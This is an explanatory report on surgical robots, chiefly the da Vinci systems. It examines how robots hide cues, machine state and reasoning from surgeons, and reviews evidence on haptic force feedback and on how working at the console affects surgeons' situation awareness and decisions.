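# Surgical Robots, Clinical Judgement and the Surgeon's Situation Awareness: Risks of Opaque Automation in the Operating Room

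## What do surgical robots do, and in what sense are they opaque?

In robot-assisted surgery, a powered, computer-controlled device holds or moves the instruments, usually under a surgeon's direct control. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices may be sold in the country, cleared the first such machine, AESOP, in 1993 (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*). AESOP positioned an endoscope, the rod-shaped camera that surgeons pass into the body through a small cut. Robots now help surgeons remove prostates and rectal tumours, prepare bone for artificial knees and hips, take biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplant.

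The best-known surgical robots are the da Vinci systems, made by the Californian company Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) counted about 3,153,000 da Vinci procedures in 2025, up roughly 18% from 2,683,000 in 2024. The company's second-quarter results (Intuitive, 2026) reported an installed base of 11,710 systems at 30 June 2026 and forecast procedure growth of 13.5% to 15.5% for the year, which would bring the 2026 total to around 3.6 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) reported that surgeons were doing more than 10,000 procedures a day on the company's systems in the third quarter.

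Surgical robots give surgeons a magnified, three-dimensional view and instruments steadier than a bare hand. They also put a computer, and often several metres, between the surgeon and the patient. Surgical judgement depends on what the surgeon perceives, such as the look and feel of the tissue, a change in the anaesthetist's voice, or a nurse's hesitation. If the robot filters some of that out, the surgeon may operate with great precision but an incomplete picture of the situation.

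### An operation from start to finish

A da Vinci has three main parts. The patient cart carries the robotic arms, the vision cart handles the camera's picture, and the console is where the surgeon views the operation and moves the instruments. An operation for rectal cancer shows how a team uses them.

The surgical team starts the operation by hand, with the robot standing to one side. *Update on Robotic Total Mesorectal Excision for Rectal Cancer* describes a technique in which the team lays the patient on a foam pad that prevents sliding, with the legs in stirrups, and tilts the table 20 to 25 degrees head-down and 20 to 25 degrees to the right. The surgeon passes a needle through the abdominal wall and pumps in gas to a pressure of 12 millimetres of mercury, which lifts the wall off the organs to make room to work. The surgeon then inserts the ports, which are narrow tubes for the camera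 and instruments. One port is 12 millimetres wide, four 8-millimetre ports sit in a straight line, and another 8-millimetre port goes in the left flank. The surgeon leaves 6 to 8 centimetres between ports so that the robot's arms are less likely to collide outside the body.

Next the team docks the robot by bringing the patient cart to the table and attaching its arms to the ports. *Implementation of robotic rectal surgery training programme* describes the sequence. Staff choose the "left lower abdomen" setting and roll the cart in from the patient's left. They line up a green laser, which shines down from the cart's overhead boom, with one of the ports. They put the camera through that port, point it at the place where the rectum meets the colon, and select this as the target. The cart then moves its boom into position. Finally the team attaches the remaining arms and inserts the instruments,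 in this case two kinds of forceps and scissors that cut with electric current.

Detaching the robot from the patient, called undocking, also takes skill. *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* (2025) reports the steps that a panel agreed trainees must master, including removing every instrument before undocking and knowing the emergency undocking procedure.

Once the arms are in place, the surgeon leaves the table, sits at the console and leans into the viewer. Each eye sees a separate monitor fed by its own camera channel, and the brain combines the two images into one with depth. The surgeon holds a pair of controls below the screen. While looking into the viewer, the surgeon can see the inside of the abdomen extremely well but can hardly see the operating room.

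A bedside assistant has to stay with the patient, changing instruments, applying suction and keeping clear of the robot's arms, which swing about as the surgeon works. Catchpole, Bisantz and colleagues (2019), in *Human factors in robotic assisted surgery*, describe this as a sort of dance with the robot. Screens around the room show the team the picture from the surgeon's camera. The surgeon and assistant also use this picture to communicate. A surgeon who wants a spot rinsed can centre the camera on it or zoom in, and the assistant can answer by gesturing with an instrument inside the patient. Otherwise, they talk through a microphone and loudspeaker.

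### From hand to instrument

The da Vinci is teleoperated. It reproduces the surgeon's hand movements and makes no decisions of its own about the operation. Sensors in the controls measure where the surgeon's hands are, but a computer alters the signal before motors move the instrument. Three of these alterations matter here.

Motion scaling shrinks the surgeon's hand movements. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* (2011), which describes an earlier da Vinci, gives ratios of up to 5:1, at which a five-centimetre hand movement moves the instrument tip one centimetre. Tremor filtering removes shake, and on the same machine it cut out any hand motion faster than 6 cycles a second. That threshold is sensible because ordinary hand tremor runs at roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second and deliberate surgical movements are mostly much slower. The filter sorts movements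 by frequency and has no information about what the surgeon intended.

The clutch uncouples hand from instrument. Suppose the surgeon's right hand has drifted to the edge of its comfortable range. Pressing the clutch makes the instrument hold still while the hand moves back to the middle; on release, the instrument follows the hand again from where it stopped. People do the same thing with a computer mouse when they reach the edge of the desk and lift it. Put together, the rule is roughly this:

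instrument movement = (hand movement since the last coupling, with fast vibration removed) ÷ scaling ratio

With a scalpel, a surgeon can tell roughly where the blade is with closed eyes, because it is at the end of the hand. At the console, once the surgeon has used the clutch, the position of the hand no longer shows where the instrument is. The surgeon can tell from the hand's movement how the instrument is moving, but has to look at the picture to see where it is. Some newer da Vinci instruments also return some pushing and pulling force to the hands, but surgeons still rely mostly on vision.

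### Three kinds of system and six levels of autonomy

Robotic surgery on soft tissue is mostly teleoperated. Bone allows a different approach because it holds its shape, so a scan taken before the operation is still accurate during it. In robotic knee replacement, the surgeon plans the cuts on the scan and then registers the patient by matching points on the bone to points on the scan, which lets the computer place the plan in space. Some robots then enforce the plan as a boundary. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon guides by hand a saw mounted on the robot's arm, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. Other robots do the cutting themselves. TSolution One, which Lee and colleagues contrast with da Vinci, mills the bone while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor.

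Advisory software analyses the video or a scan and adds something to what the surgeon sees, such as a coloured overlay on a structure or a warning that an instrument is close to one, but it does not move any instruments. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) expects such software to reach hospitals well before robots that operate independently. It can run on the same screen as a teleoperated robot, so a single operation may involve more than one kind of system.

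Researchers grade a robot's autonomy, usually from 0 to 5, by how much of a task it plans and carries out itself. Lee and colleagues applied such a scale to all 49 surgical robots they found after screening 37,981 records in FDA databases.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Cleared robots, to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | There is no robot | Everything, by hand | Not counted |
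| 1: robot assistance | Reproduces, steadies or constrains the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Chooses the action and supplies its settings | 4 (8%) |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Generates plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or revises the plan, then supervises | 3 (6%) |
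| 4: high-level autonomy | Selects a plan, carries it out and makes minor changes | Approves the plan, supervises and can step in | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure without approval | May supervise and step in | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of this kind, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) still relies on this one, but it is becoming dated. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by an FDA official, includes two later clearances: Maestro, whose software automatically moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture, and a program that tracks instruments on the screen. The count also weights rarely used and common designs equally, so the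 86% is a share of models, not of operations. Weighted by use, level 1 would probably have an even larger share, given the millions of da Vinci procedures.

Sources grade robots differently even when the robots do similar work, such as cutting bone to an agreed plan while a clinician watches. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (2026) grades autonomous bone milling at level 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026), on dental implants, places robots that drill the jaw autonomously at level 2. The sources disagree partly about what to grade. Lee and colleagues' grade depends largely on who draws up the plan, whereas *Surgery 4.0* focuses on who performs the cut. A claim that a robot "has reached level 4" is therefore of little use without knowing whose scale it refers to.

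### Three forms of opacity

In this report, a surgical robot is opaque if it hides any of these from the surgeon: cues from the patient and the room, the machine's own state, or the reasons for its output. People often use the word for the last of these, when nobody can follow how a computer system arrived at an answer.

Cues are hidden largely because the surgeon sits at a console, away from the operating table. Catchpole and colleagues give the example of a request for an instrument. At the table, the surgeon sees someone turn to fetch it, and sees them hesitate if it is not the instrument they expected, but a surgeon at the console misses that small warning. The team, in turn, can no longer judge from the surgeon's face and posture how the operation is going. Touch is also a hidden cue, because the surgeon's fingers never meet the tissue.

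The surgeon can also lose track of the machine's own state. The camera shows only part of the abdomen, and an instrument that has slipped out of the frame is still inside the patient on a powered arm, and may still move with the surgeon's hand. One of the products in Agler's presentation, made by Covidien, marks on the screen the point where an instrument left the view. The product's existence shows that a manufacturer thought the problem worth solving, though not how often lost instruments do harm. Bone-cutting robots have a similar problem. If the registration is off by two millimetres, the display can show the saw inside its boundary while the blade is cutting two millimetres from where it should.

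Software that advises the surgeon can hide the reasons for its advice. For example, it might colour a tube in the surgical field green to identify it as the duct the surgeon means to cut. A senior colleague who pointed at the same tube could explain that it is the only one that runs into the gallbladder. Such software commonly relies on a neural network, which computes its output from a very large number of numerical weights, and the surgeon sees only a colour and perhaps a percentage.

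US law already takes this difference into account. Agler explains that decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that processes medical images fails another of the conditions, so an overlay on surgical video counts as a device even if the surgeon can review the basis for what it shows. It can be hard even to find out whether a robot contains such software. Lee and colleagues found machine-learning features in the FDA records of two robots, and three more robots whose makers advertised such features although the FDA summaries did not mention them.

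A serious objection to all this, at least for da Vinci, is that teleoperation is not automation, since the surgeon makes every cut. The FDA has taken much the same position since 2015. It prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, cleared systems need the surgeon's direct and continuous control and so have no autonomy. That description is fair for da Vinci, though less so for TSolution One. If da Vinci is only a tool that carries out the surgeon's movements, worries about opaque automation look misplaced.

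The objection is right about decisions. A plain teleoperated robot makes no recommendations, so it has no hidden reasoning, and that form of opacity appears only when a hospital adds advisory or planning software. But the surgeon would miss the same cues even if the console worked by cables and pulleys, because the causes are the surgeon's seat, the viewer and the camera's narrow field of view. Most of the problem of hidden machine state also remains. The surgeon needs to know where an instrument outside the frame is, what scaling ratio is in force and where the arms are over the patient, but may not know these things.

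Whether to call a surgical robot "automation" matters less once one asks which functions it has taken over. *The robotic PIANO* (2026) recommends asking this, and separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this scheme, da Vinci automates a small part of carrying out actions (the filter, the scaling and the self-positioning boom) and none of the choosing, but it controls nearly all the visual information the surgeon gets. Catchpole and colleagues do treat robotic surgery as automation, and place it in a line of research that goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

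That research should be applied with care here, because much of it concerns people who watch a machine work. Agler lists loss of situational awareness as a risk of autonomous devices because a user who has less to do with the device loses track of it and of the patient. A surgeon at a console is busy with both hands for hours, and may well miss things, but probably not from boredom. Robotic surgery should also be compared with ordinary keyhole surgery, where the surgeon already works from a screen with long instruments and some of the losses already occur. Catchpole and colleagues say that robotic surgery makes one of these, the loss of non-verbal cues, worse.

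### What the surgeon needs to know, and how experts decide

To explain what surgeons lose when a robot is opaque, we need an account of what a well-informed surgeon has in mind. The usual account is situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed for pilots. Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The Neurosurgical Atlas' *Situation Awareness* summarises these as "What? So what? Now what?"

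In the rectal operation, a surgeon might notice dark blood gathering at the lower edge of the picture (perception), realise that a small vein has torn (comprehension) and foresee that the blood will cover the view within half a minute unless the assistant applies suction (projection). Each step depends on the one before, so a surgeon who does not see the blood cannot work out where it came from.

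In the Atlas's example, a visibly bleeding vessel may draw the surgeon's attention, or falling blood pressure may prompt the surgeon to look for a bleed that is not yet visible. The second process is more likely to fail at a console, because the blood pressure is usually on a monitor outside the viewer and somebody has to tell the surgeon. Losing track of the robot's state mainly impairs anticipation, because a surgeon who has forgotten about a grasper outside the frame cannot foresee what the next hand movement will do to the bowel beside it. Unexplained advice affects comprehension, because it gives the surgeon a conclusion without the information needed to check it.

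Good situation awareness doesn't guarantee a good decision. The most influential account of how experts decide under time pressure is the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues built in the 1980s from interviews with experienced fire commanders. The commanders mostly did not compare options, although Klein had expected them to. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, and so had a sense of which cues mattered, what to expect next, what they could hope to achieve and which course of action usually worked. If there was time, they imagined carrying out that action. They adjusted it if they foresaw trouble, and considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. When the situation was unclear, they first looked for a story that would explain the cues.

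Surgeons will find this familiar. Bright blood that spurts in time with the pulse means an artery, and the surgeon reaches to clamp it before deliberating. Dark blood that wells up means a vein, for which pressure and a little patience may be enough. The model also explains how an expert discovers a mistake. Recognition creates expectations, so when pressure fails to slow the bleeding, the surgeon notices the mismatch and reconsiders.

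In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist far more sceptical of expert intuition, agreed that such intuition deserves trust only where the surroundings offer regular cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them from feedback. A robot could withhold a cue that an experienced surgeon relies on to recognise a situation, or change the cues so that patterns learned in open surgery no longer quite fit. It could also help, since a magnified, three-dimensional view may show the edge of a tumour or the plane between two tissues better than the naked eye does. Surgeons can learn new patterns too. A surgeon who used to judge by feel how hard to pull on the bowel can learn to judge it from how the tissue stretches and pales, though Klein's model gives no estimate of how many operations that takes.

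## What is lost when the surgeon can no longer feel tissue?

When surgeons say that the console takes away touch, they mean two senses. The sense of force comes from the muscles, tendons and joints, and lets a surgeon judge how hard something is pushing or pulling back. Skin touch lets the fingertips pick up texture, an edge or a pulse. Engineers call the touch sensations a machine returns to the hands haptic feedback, and divide it into the same two kinds. Force feedback pushes against the hand through the controls, while tactile feedback presses on the skin or vibrates against it.

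Open surgery lets the surgeon sense both skin touch and force. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* points out that open surgeons can examine a structure with their fingers and feel the resistance change as they dissect and sew. Keyhole surgery removes most skin touch because a handle and a long shaft separate the fingers from the tissue. Some force still travels up the shaft, but friction in the port distorts it, and the shaft pivots at the abdominal wall like a lever, which changes how strong the force feels. A teleoperated robot without force feedback has no mechanical link between hand and tissue, so the surgeon feels nothing from the tissue.

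| Task | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery | Robot without force feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the plane between two tissues | The fingers feel where tissue gives way and where it holds | The handle carries a muffled resistance | The surgeon watches whether the tissue parts |
| Finding a tumour below the surface | The fingers feel a lump and its edges | Probing may reveal a hard spot, but hardly its outline | The surgeon watches how the surface dents |
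| Tightening a suture | The thread pulls on the fingers | Some of the pull reaches the handle | The surgeon watches the thread and the edges of the wound |

The ability to feel a hidden tumour is the hardest of these to replace. Tissue planes and suture threads give the surgeon visual cues, but a small tumour deep in a lung may not change the surface at all. The surgeon then has to find it some other way, perhaps with an ultrasound probe or with dye that a colleague injected before the operation.

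### Reading force by eye

Besides watching tissue stretch and pale, surgeons learn to judge the tension on a suture by its shape. A slack thread curves but straightens as it tightens, and the tissue puckers where the stitch pulls on it. *Towards a Robotic Minimally Invasive Surgery Assessment and Augmentation Platform* (2023) calls this skill visual-haptic acuity and says experts develop it over years of operating on real patients.

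The surgeon is in effect estimating force with the rule for a spring, that force equals stiffness times stretch. The surgeon sees the stretch and judges the stiffness from experience. This works well on soft, familiar tissue in plain view, but it is harder on stiff tissue, which hardly moves. If a pull of 3 newtons (roughly the weight of a 300-gram object) stretches healthy tissue by 10 millimetres, it will stretch scar tissue that is ten times stiffer by only 1 millimetre, which is easy to miss. Tension in thread is also hard to see, because once the thread is straight it looks much the same whether it is snug or about to break.

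Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025), in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, note that surgeons also find it harder to see static forces and forces on tissue that is already under tension. When a grasper has held the bowel aside for twenty minutes, for example, there is no new movement from which to judge the force. Surgeons cannot judge force by sight at all outside the camera's view, a risk that Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026) raise alongside rigid tissue and broken sutures in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*.

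Judging force by sight also takes effort. *Simulation training with haptic feedback of instrument vibrations reduces resident workload* describes a trial with 12 trainee surgeons, based partly on the idea that new surgeons tire partly because they must see what they would otherwise feel. One group felt the instruments' vibrations during the first four of five simulated stomach operations. That group reported a lower workload than the control group in the fourth operation and in the fifth, when the vibrations were off.

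Surgeons may press harder when they judge stiffness by eye, even if they judge it correctly. *Evaluating the benefit of contact-force feedback in robotic surgery* reports a test of the Saroa, an air-driven Japanese robot that returns force to the surgeon's hands. Nine junior and 11 senior surgeons estimated the stiffness of various materials with the feedback on and off. Their estimates were about equally accurate either way, but the median peak force was 6.9 newtons without feedback and 5.0 with it, and the difference was larger among the juniors. This may be because a surgeon relying on sight has to make a dent big enough to see, and by the spring rule, a bigger dent takes more force.

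### What a robot could return to the hand

A simple model describes what a surgeon feels through a robot, and why engineers can't just turn the feeling up. It has two settings, *a* for movement and *b* for force:

tip movement = *a* × hand movement

hand force = *b* × tip force

Suppose the tip presses on tissue of stiffness *K*, so that tip force = *K* × tip movement. Putting the three together gives

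hand force = *a* × *b* × *K* × hand movement

and the tissue therefore feels as though its stiffness were *a* × *b* × *K*.

Suppose a robot scales motion down 3:1 (*a* = 1/3) and returns force at full size (*b* = 1), and the tissue's stiffness is 0.3 newtons per millimetre. When the surgeon's hand moves 30 millimetres, the tip moves 10 and the tissue pushes back with 3 newtons. The hand feels the correct force, but over 30 millimetres of travel instead of 10, so the tissue seems to have a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per millimetre, a third of the true value. On a robot without force feedback, *b* = 0, so the felt stiffness is zero whatever the true stiffness *K* is, and liver, bone and empty space all feel the same.

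To make the tissue feel as stiff as it really is, the robot would need *b* = 3, which triples every force. This can help in very delicate work. Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023) explain in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* that in retinal surgery, a robot can enlarge forces too faint for a human hand to notice.

The returned force causes a problem because it moves the hand, which moves the tip. The tissue pushes the hand back a little, the tip retreats, the force drops, and the hand comes forward again. Friction and the arm's natural damping normally stop this oscillation within a moment, but delay counteracts them. If the force arrives late by a time *T*, the hand receives the push from the tip's earlier position. While the hand is retreating, it gets the stronger push from deeper in the tissue, and while it is advancing, it gets a push that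 is too weak. In both cases, the error in the force acts in the direction the hand is already moving.

The size of the effect follows from the same equation. For a short delay, the earlier position is roughly the present position minus speed × *T*. The late force therefore differs from the correct one by *a* × *b* × *K* × *T* × speed, which acts like damping in reverse. The wobble dies out only if

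damping of the hand and controls > *a* × *b* × *K* × *T*

As an invented but plausible example, suppose the damping is 5 newtons for each metre per second of speed, *a* is still 1/3, *b* is still 1, and the delay is one millisecond. For the soft tissue above, the right-hand side is 0.1, well below the damping. If the tip hits something hard, with a stiffness of 9,000 newtons per metre, the right-hand side rises to 3, which is still safe. Doubling either *b* or the delay raises it to 6, which exceeds the damping, and the controls start to shake. A robot could therefore feel steady on bowel but shake when its instrument touches bone. Real machines have filters and mechanical play that shift the threshold, but the trade-off remains, and it gets worse if the surgeon operates over a long-distance connection.

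Showing the force on a screen avoids the problem because a display doesn't push on the surgeon's hand, but it is a weaker substitute. *Tactile Perception Technologies and Their Applications in Minimally Invasive Surgery* reviews experiments in which such displays made up for only part of the missing force feedback and helped people new to robots more than experienced users.

### When the hands don't match the picture

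The sense of touch in the skin may also help the surgeon keep track of the instruments. People can pass a pen from one hand to the other with their eyes shut because they can feel where each hand is and when the pen has arrived. At the console, using the clutch can leave the surgeon's hands out of alignment with the instruments.

Abiri, Tao and colleagues (2017), in *Visual–perceptual mismatch in robotic surgery*, tested how the loss of touch affects performance. They recruited 45 people aged 16 to 30 who had never used a surgical robot and gave each two minutes of practice on an older da Vinci. Each participant then picked up a peg with one instrument, turned it, passed it to the other instrument and put it down on the opposite side, repeating the task five times in all.

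One group worked with their hands and instruments aligned. For a second group, the experimenters had used the clutch beforehand to set the right control 10 centimetres higher than the left, although the instrument tips were level on the screen. A third group had the same mismatch, but sensors on the graspers measured their grip and air-driven pads pressed on their fingertips so that they could feel it. Nobody was allowed to use the clutch during the task.

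The mismatched group dropped more pegs than the aligned group (p = 0.011, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 90 experiments) and took longer to finish. Adding touch brought the time back to about that of the aligned group. It may also have reduced the drops, but that result was less certain (p = 0.088). A successful pass took about as long in all three groups, so most of the extra time probably went on dropping pegs and starting again.

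The experiment lacked a fourth group with aligned hands and added touch, so it cannot show whether touch corrected the mismatch or would have made anyone faster. The mismatch was also close to the largest the controls allowed, and a surgeon who notices one can realign the hands with the clutch. The result does support the idea, at least for beginners, that a console can disrupt the sense of where one's hands are and that touch can partly compensate.

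### What the pooled experiments found

Bergholz and colleagues pooled 56 studies from 2013 to 2022, with 768 participants in total, that compared people's performance on a teleoperated robot with and without haptic feedback. They combined the different measurements using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect and anything under 0.2 is negligible.

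Across everyone, the effects were large. Feedback reduced the force people applied (*g* = 0.83) and the time they took (0.83), and it improved accuracy (1.50). People also succeeded more often (0.80), mostly in tests of picking out the right piece of tissue by pressing on it. The picture changes when the results are split by experience:

| Benefit of feedback (Hedges' *g*) | No surgical training | Novices, up to a year's practice | Experts |
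|---|---|---|---|
| Less force | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Less time | 1.21 | −0.24 (not significant) | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Greater accuracy | 1.87 | 1.20 | 2.78 (two groups only) |

(The paper's text gives 0.84 for force among novices, where its table has 0.68.)

The estimate of 0.15 is the best available evidence for the view that experts can manage without touch. But it rests on ten observations, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.18 to 0.47, is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one. The accuracy figure suggests the opposite, though two groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

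Feedback also reduced force by different amounts depending on the task. The reduction was largest when people threaded a catheter through blood vessels (1.72), where the surgeon normally has only a poor X-ray picture. Feedback made almost no difference to cutting (0.16), which the surgeon can watch closely. One would expect this pattern if sight can largely replace touch when the view is good. Force feedback alone had a larger effect (0.96) than feedback to the skin alone (0.36), and combinations had the largest (1.39).

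These experiments were small, averaging about 14 people each, and many used laboratory prototypes. They also varied widely. Based on the meta-analysis, a comparable new study of success rates could find anything from a strong harm to a very strong benefit.

Nobody seems to have pooled the experiments again since, and newer reviews mostly describe how little of this technology has reached hospitals. In *Tactile Feedback in Robot‐Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery*, Colan, Davila and Hasegawa (2024) found that feedback to the skin was still largely confined to research. In *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*, Abayazid (2026) describes clinical adoption of haptics in general as limited.

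### Force feedback on the da Vinci 5

The main exception is the da Vinci 5, which Intuitive launched in the United States in March 2024. Some of its instruments have strain gauges in the tips, small sensors whose electrical signal changes as the metal bends. According to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe*, these sensors measure pushes and pulls about 1,000 times a second, and the surgeon feels the forces through the hand controls. The surgeon can set the feedback to low, medium or high, which amounts to choosing *b*, or turn it off. In 2025 Intuitive added an on-screen dial that shows the force.

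The system restores only part of the feeling that surgeons lose when they operate with a robot. Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, explain that it doesn't convey grip or skin touch, so a surgeon can feel how hard an instrument is pulling on the bowel but not how hard its jaws are squeezing. Users also typically can't feel forces below 0.5 newtons. On the soft tissue in the worked example, the instrument's tip would sink in nearly 2 millimetres before the surgeon felt anything.

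Servais and colleagues ran a randomised bench trial with 29 surgeons who had each done fewer than 50 robotic operations in the previous five years. Fifteen surgeons sewed artificial models, pig bladder and pig aorta with feedback, and 14 did so without it. The feedback group used less force on average (1.96 newtons against 2.53) and made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise against 0.88), with fewer broken and frayed sutures. However, most of the gap in force was already present in the first round, when everyone had the feedback off (2.28 newtons against 2.73). The difference in errors is more convincing, because the groups did not differ significantly in errors in that round.

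Kneuertz and colleagues report a second bench study, in which surgeons with a range of experience retracted, dissected and sutured. Compared with no feedback, the high feedback setting reduced peak force by 36% in retraction, 41% in dissection and 55% in suturing.

Research on living animals has used other robots, and concerns grip more than pushing and pulling. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023) had six people move grains of puffed rice with the Saroa. Average grip force fell from 2.14 newtons to 0.63 when the feedback was on, and it also fell when four of them removed parts of pig lungs. Kneuertz and colleagues cite another Saroa study, in beagles, in which grips above 2 newtons damaged the lung and liver more than other organs. They add that da Vinci 5 surgeons on the medium and high settings mostly stayed under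 2 newtons. But the da Vinci figure excludes grip force, so the comparison is of little use in judging whether the tissue was safe.

Their own study, the largest from real operations, covers 444 chest operations by 73 American surgeons between March 2024 and April 2025. Median force was 1.79 newtons with feedback off, 1.67 on low, 1.45 on medium and 1.32 on high. Forces above 6.5 newtons also became rarer with feedback, but even with it off they took up only 0.0022% of the time force was applied, or about a tenth of a second in ninety minutes.

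The surgeons chose the feedback settings themselves, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. A surgeon might well pick the high setting for delicate work and turn the feedback off for a heavy pull, which would produce the same pattern even if the feedback had no effect.

Nishi and colleagues studied 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert surgeon in Japan. When an instrument was holding tissue out of the way, average force fell from 3.07 newtons with feedback off to 2.03 on the medium setting. When the surgeon was pulling tissue to open the plane for cutting, the average hardly changed, but the median peak fell from 36 newtons to 10. The surgeon avoided the high setting because the push on the hands felt too strong and might have interfered with smooth pulling. The three operations without feedback came first, so some of the improvement may be due to the surgeon getting used to a new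 machine. Kneuertz and colleagues state that the system doesn't quantify force above 6.5 newtons, which is hard to reconcile with a logged peak of 36. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the peaks until someone explains the discrepancy.

Neither study can show whether gentler handling helped patients. Kneuertz and colleagues had no data on outcomes, and 13 patients are too few to show a benefit. *Pilot study suggests robotic force feedback may reduce tissue trauma* (Moura, 2025) describes an analysis of 68 bowel operations that examined recovery of bowel function and length of stay, but the analysis was retrospective and a single surgeon performed all the operations.

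The suturing trial and the chest surgery study both list Intuitive among their authors' affiliations, and the chest surgery data came from the company's systems. Everyone who wrote the Japanese study works at the hospital where the operations took place.

The da Vinci 5 received its CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, in July 2025, according to Clarke's *da Vinci 5 Surgical System approved in Europe* (2025). Intuitive did not announce a CE mark for the force feedback instruments until September 2026, in a release carried by APA-OTS, *Intuitive bringt Innovationen für das da Vinci 5 System in Europa voran* (2026). The company said the technology could allow gentler surgery and better outcomes, citing one published paper (the chest surgery study), one paper in press and four conference presentations. In the United States, the robot's clearance for heart operations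 covers only instruments without force feedback.

### Do experienced surgeons need it?

Surgeons had done millions of da Vinci operations before the system gave any of them force feedback, and in the pooled experiments, force feedback had little effect on how much force experts used. In interviews reported in *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users* (Erstad, Fazal and colleagues, 2026), surgeons who had done more robotic operations tended to value force feedback more for teaching than for their own work.

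On the other hand, the surgeons in the chest study had done a median of 592 da Vinci operations, and they still used less force at the higher feedback settings. The surgeon in the Japanese study trains others. In the bench study of retraction, dissection and suturing, the most experienced group also used less force with the feedback on.

These findings are compatible. An expert who can see the tissue move probably gains little from feeling it as well. Touch is more useful when an instrument holds the bowel aside for half an hour, because nothing moves and the surgeon is looking elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues found the clearest drop in average force during this kind of hold, and surgeons say that sight is least reliable then. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that experts compensate well for the loss of touch in most of their work, and less well during steady pulls that they aren't watching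 closely.

It is unclear whether the reduction from 1.79 to 1.32 newtons matters to patients, because nobody has established how much force living human bowel or lung can take before it heals badly. Less force isn't always better, since a surgeon has to stretch tissue to find the plane and cut along it. Trainees have more to gain, because they haven't yet learned to judge force by eye, and improper force accounts for up to half of their technical errors, according to *Towards a Robotic Minimally Invasive Surgery Assessment and Augmentation Platform*. Even experts still lack the sense of touch that would help them find a tumour hidden below the surface.

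## What does the surgeon at the console notice and decide differently?

Surgeons disagreed about how the console affects their judgement long before anyone studied it. The first group to study it, led by Rebecca Randell, a health researcher at the University of Leeds, began by collecting existing opinions. *Embedding robotic surgery into routine practice and impacts on communication* (Randell, Honey and colleagues, 2016) drew on 228 papers and 34 websites. Some surgeons who had introduced robots warned of a "tendency for surgeons to bury themselves in the console" and block out the room. Others thought that a surgeon absorbed in the picture would be harder to distract. Most of the writers it cited were surgeons with an interest in robotic surgery, and the review did not test their ideas.

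The group turned the ideas into four theories:

- Awareness: an experienced team knows that the surgeon depends on spoken information, so it talks more about the patient's state, and the surgeon's situation awareness improves.
- Touch: surgeons work more slowly because they can't use touch to assess the situation and decide whether to carry on, though this fades with experience.
- Immersion: the console makes the surgeon more focused, which leads to better decisions and better results for patients.
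- Ergonomics: a comfortable surgeon is less tired and stressed, and so makes better decisions and converts less often. (Conversion is the decision during a keyhole or robotic operation to change to open surgery.)

For *Impact of Robotic Surgery on Decision Making*, Randell, Alvarado and colleagues (2015) interviewed 44 people about these theories between January and August 2014. They spoke to 12 surgeons, five trainee surgeons, six anaesthetists, 20 nurses and operating department practitioners, and one manager. The interviewees came from nine English hospitals, all of which were using the robot for bowel surgery.

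The interviewers described each theory and asked whether it matched the person's experience. This approach gets specific answers, but it may encourage people to agree. A surgeon at each hospital helped choose which colleagues to interview, so the sample may include too few staff who disliked the robot or didn't get on with that surgeon.

### What the teams reported

Most of the surgeons thought the console could make them less aware of what was going on around them, and described having "tunnel vision". One gave the example of asking the assistant to suck away some fluid. A surgeon at the console hears that the assistant can't reach the fluid but doesn't know why, whereas a surgeon at the table can see that something is in the way.

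The surgeons disagreed about how much this loss of awareness mattered. One felt "vastly less aware" of the room but did not think this affected the operation. Another always operated with a second consultant as a "wingman" and would have been very concerned to work without one. Only two surgeons thought they had lost no awareness. One of them kept listening to the team's banter, and the other asked about the patient from time to time. Both got information by ear, so they may have been making up for a loss they did not recognise.

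The rest of the team also thought the surgeon was less aware. They pointed out that surgeons at the console learn that the robot's arms have collided only when the instruments stop moving properly. Once, the arms nearly hit a patient's head, and a nurse had to step in. Staff saw it as their job to be the surgeon's "eyes and ears", but they mostly passed on information about the robot and less often about the patient, contrary to the awareness theory. It was therefore unclear who would tell the surgeon if the patient's condition changed.

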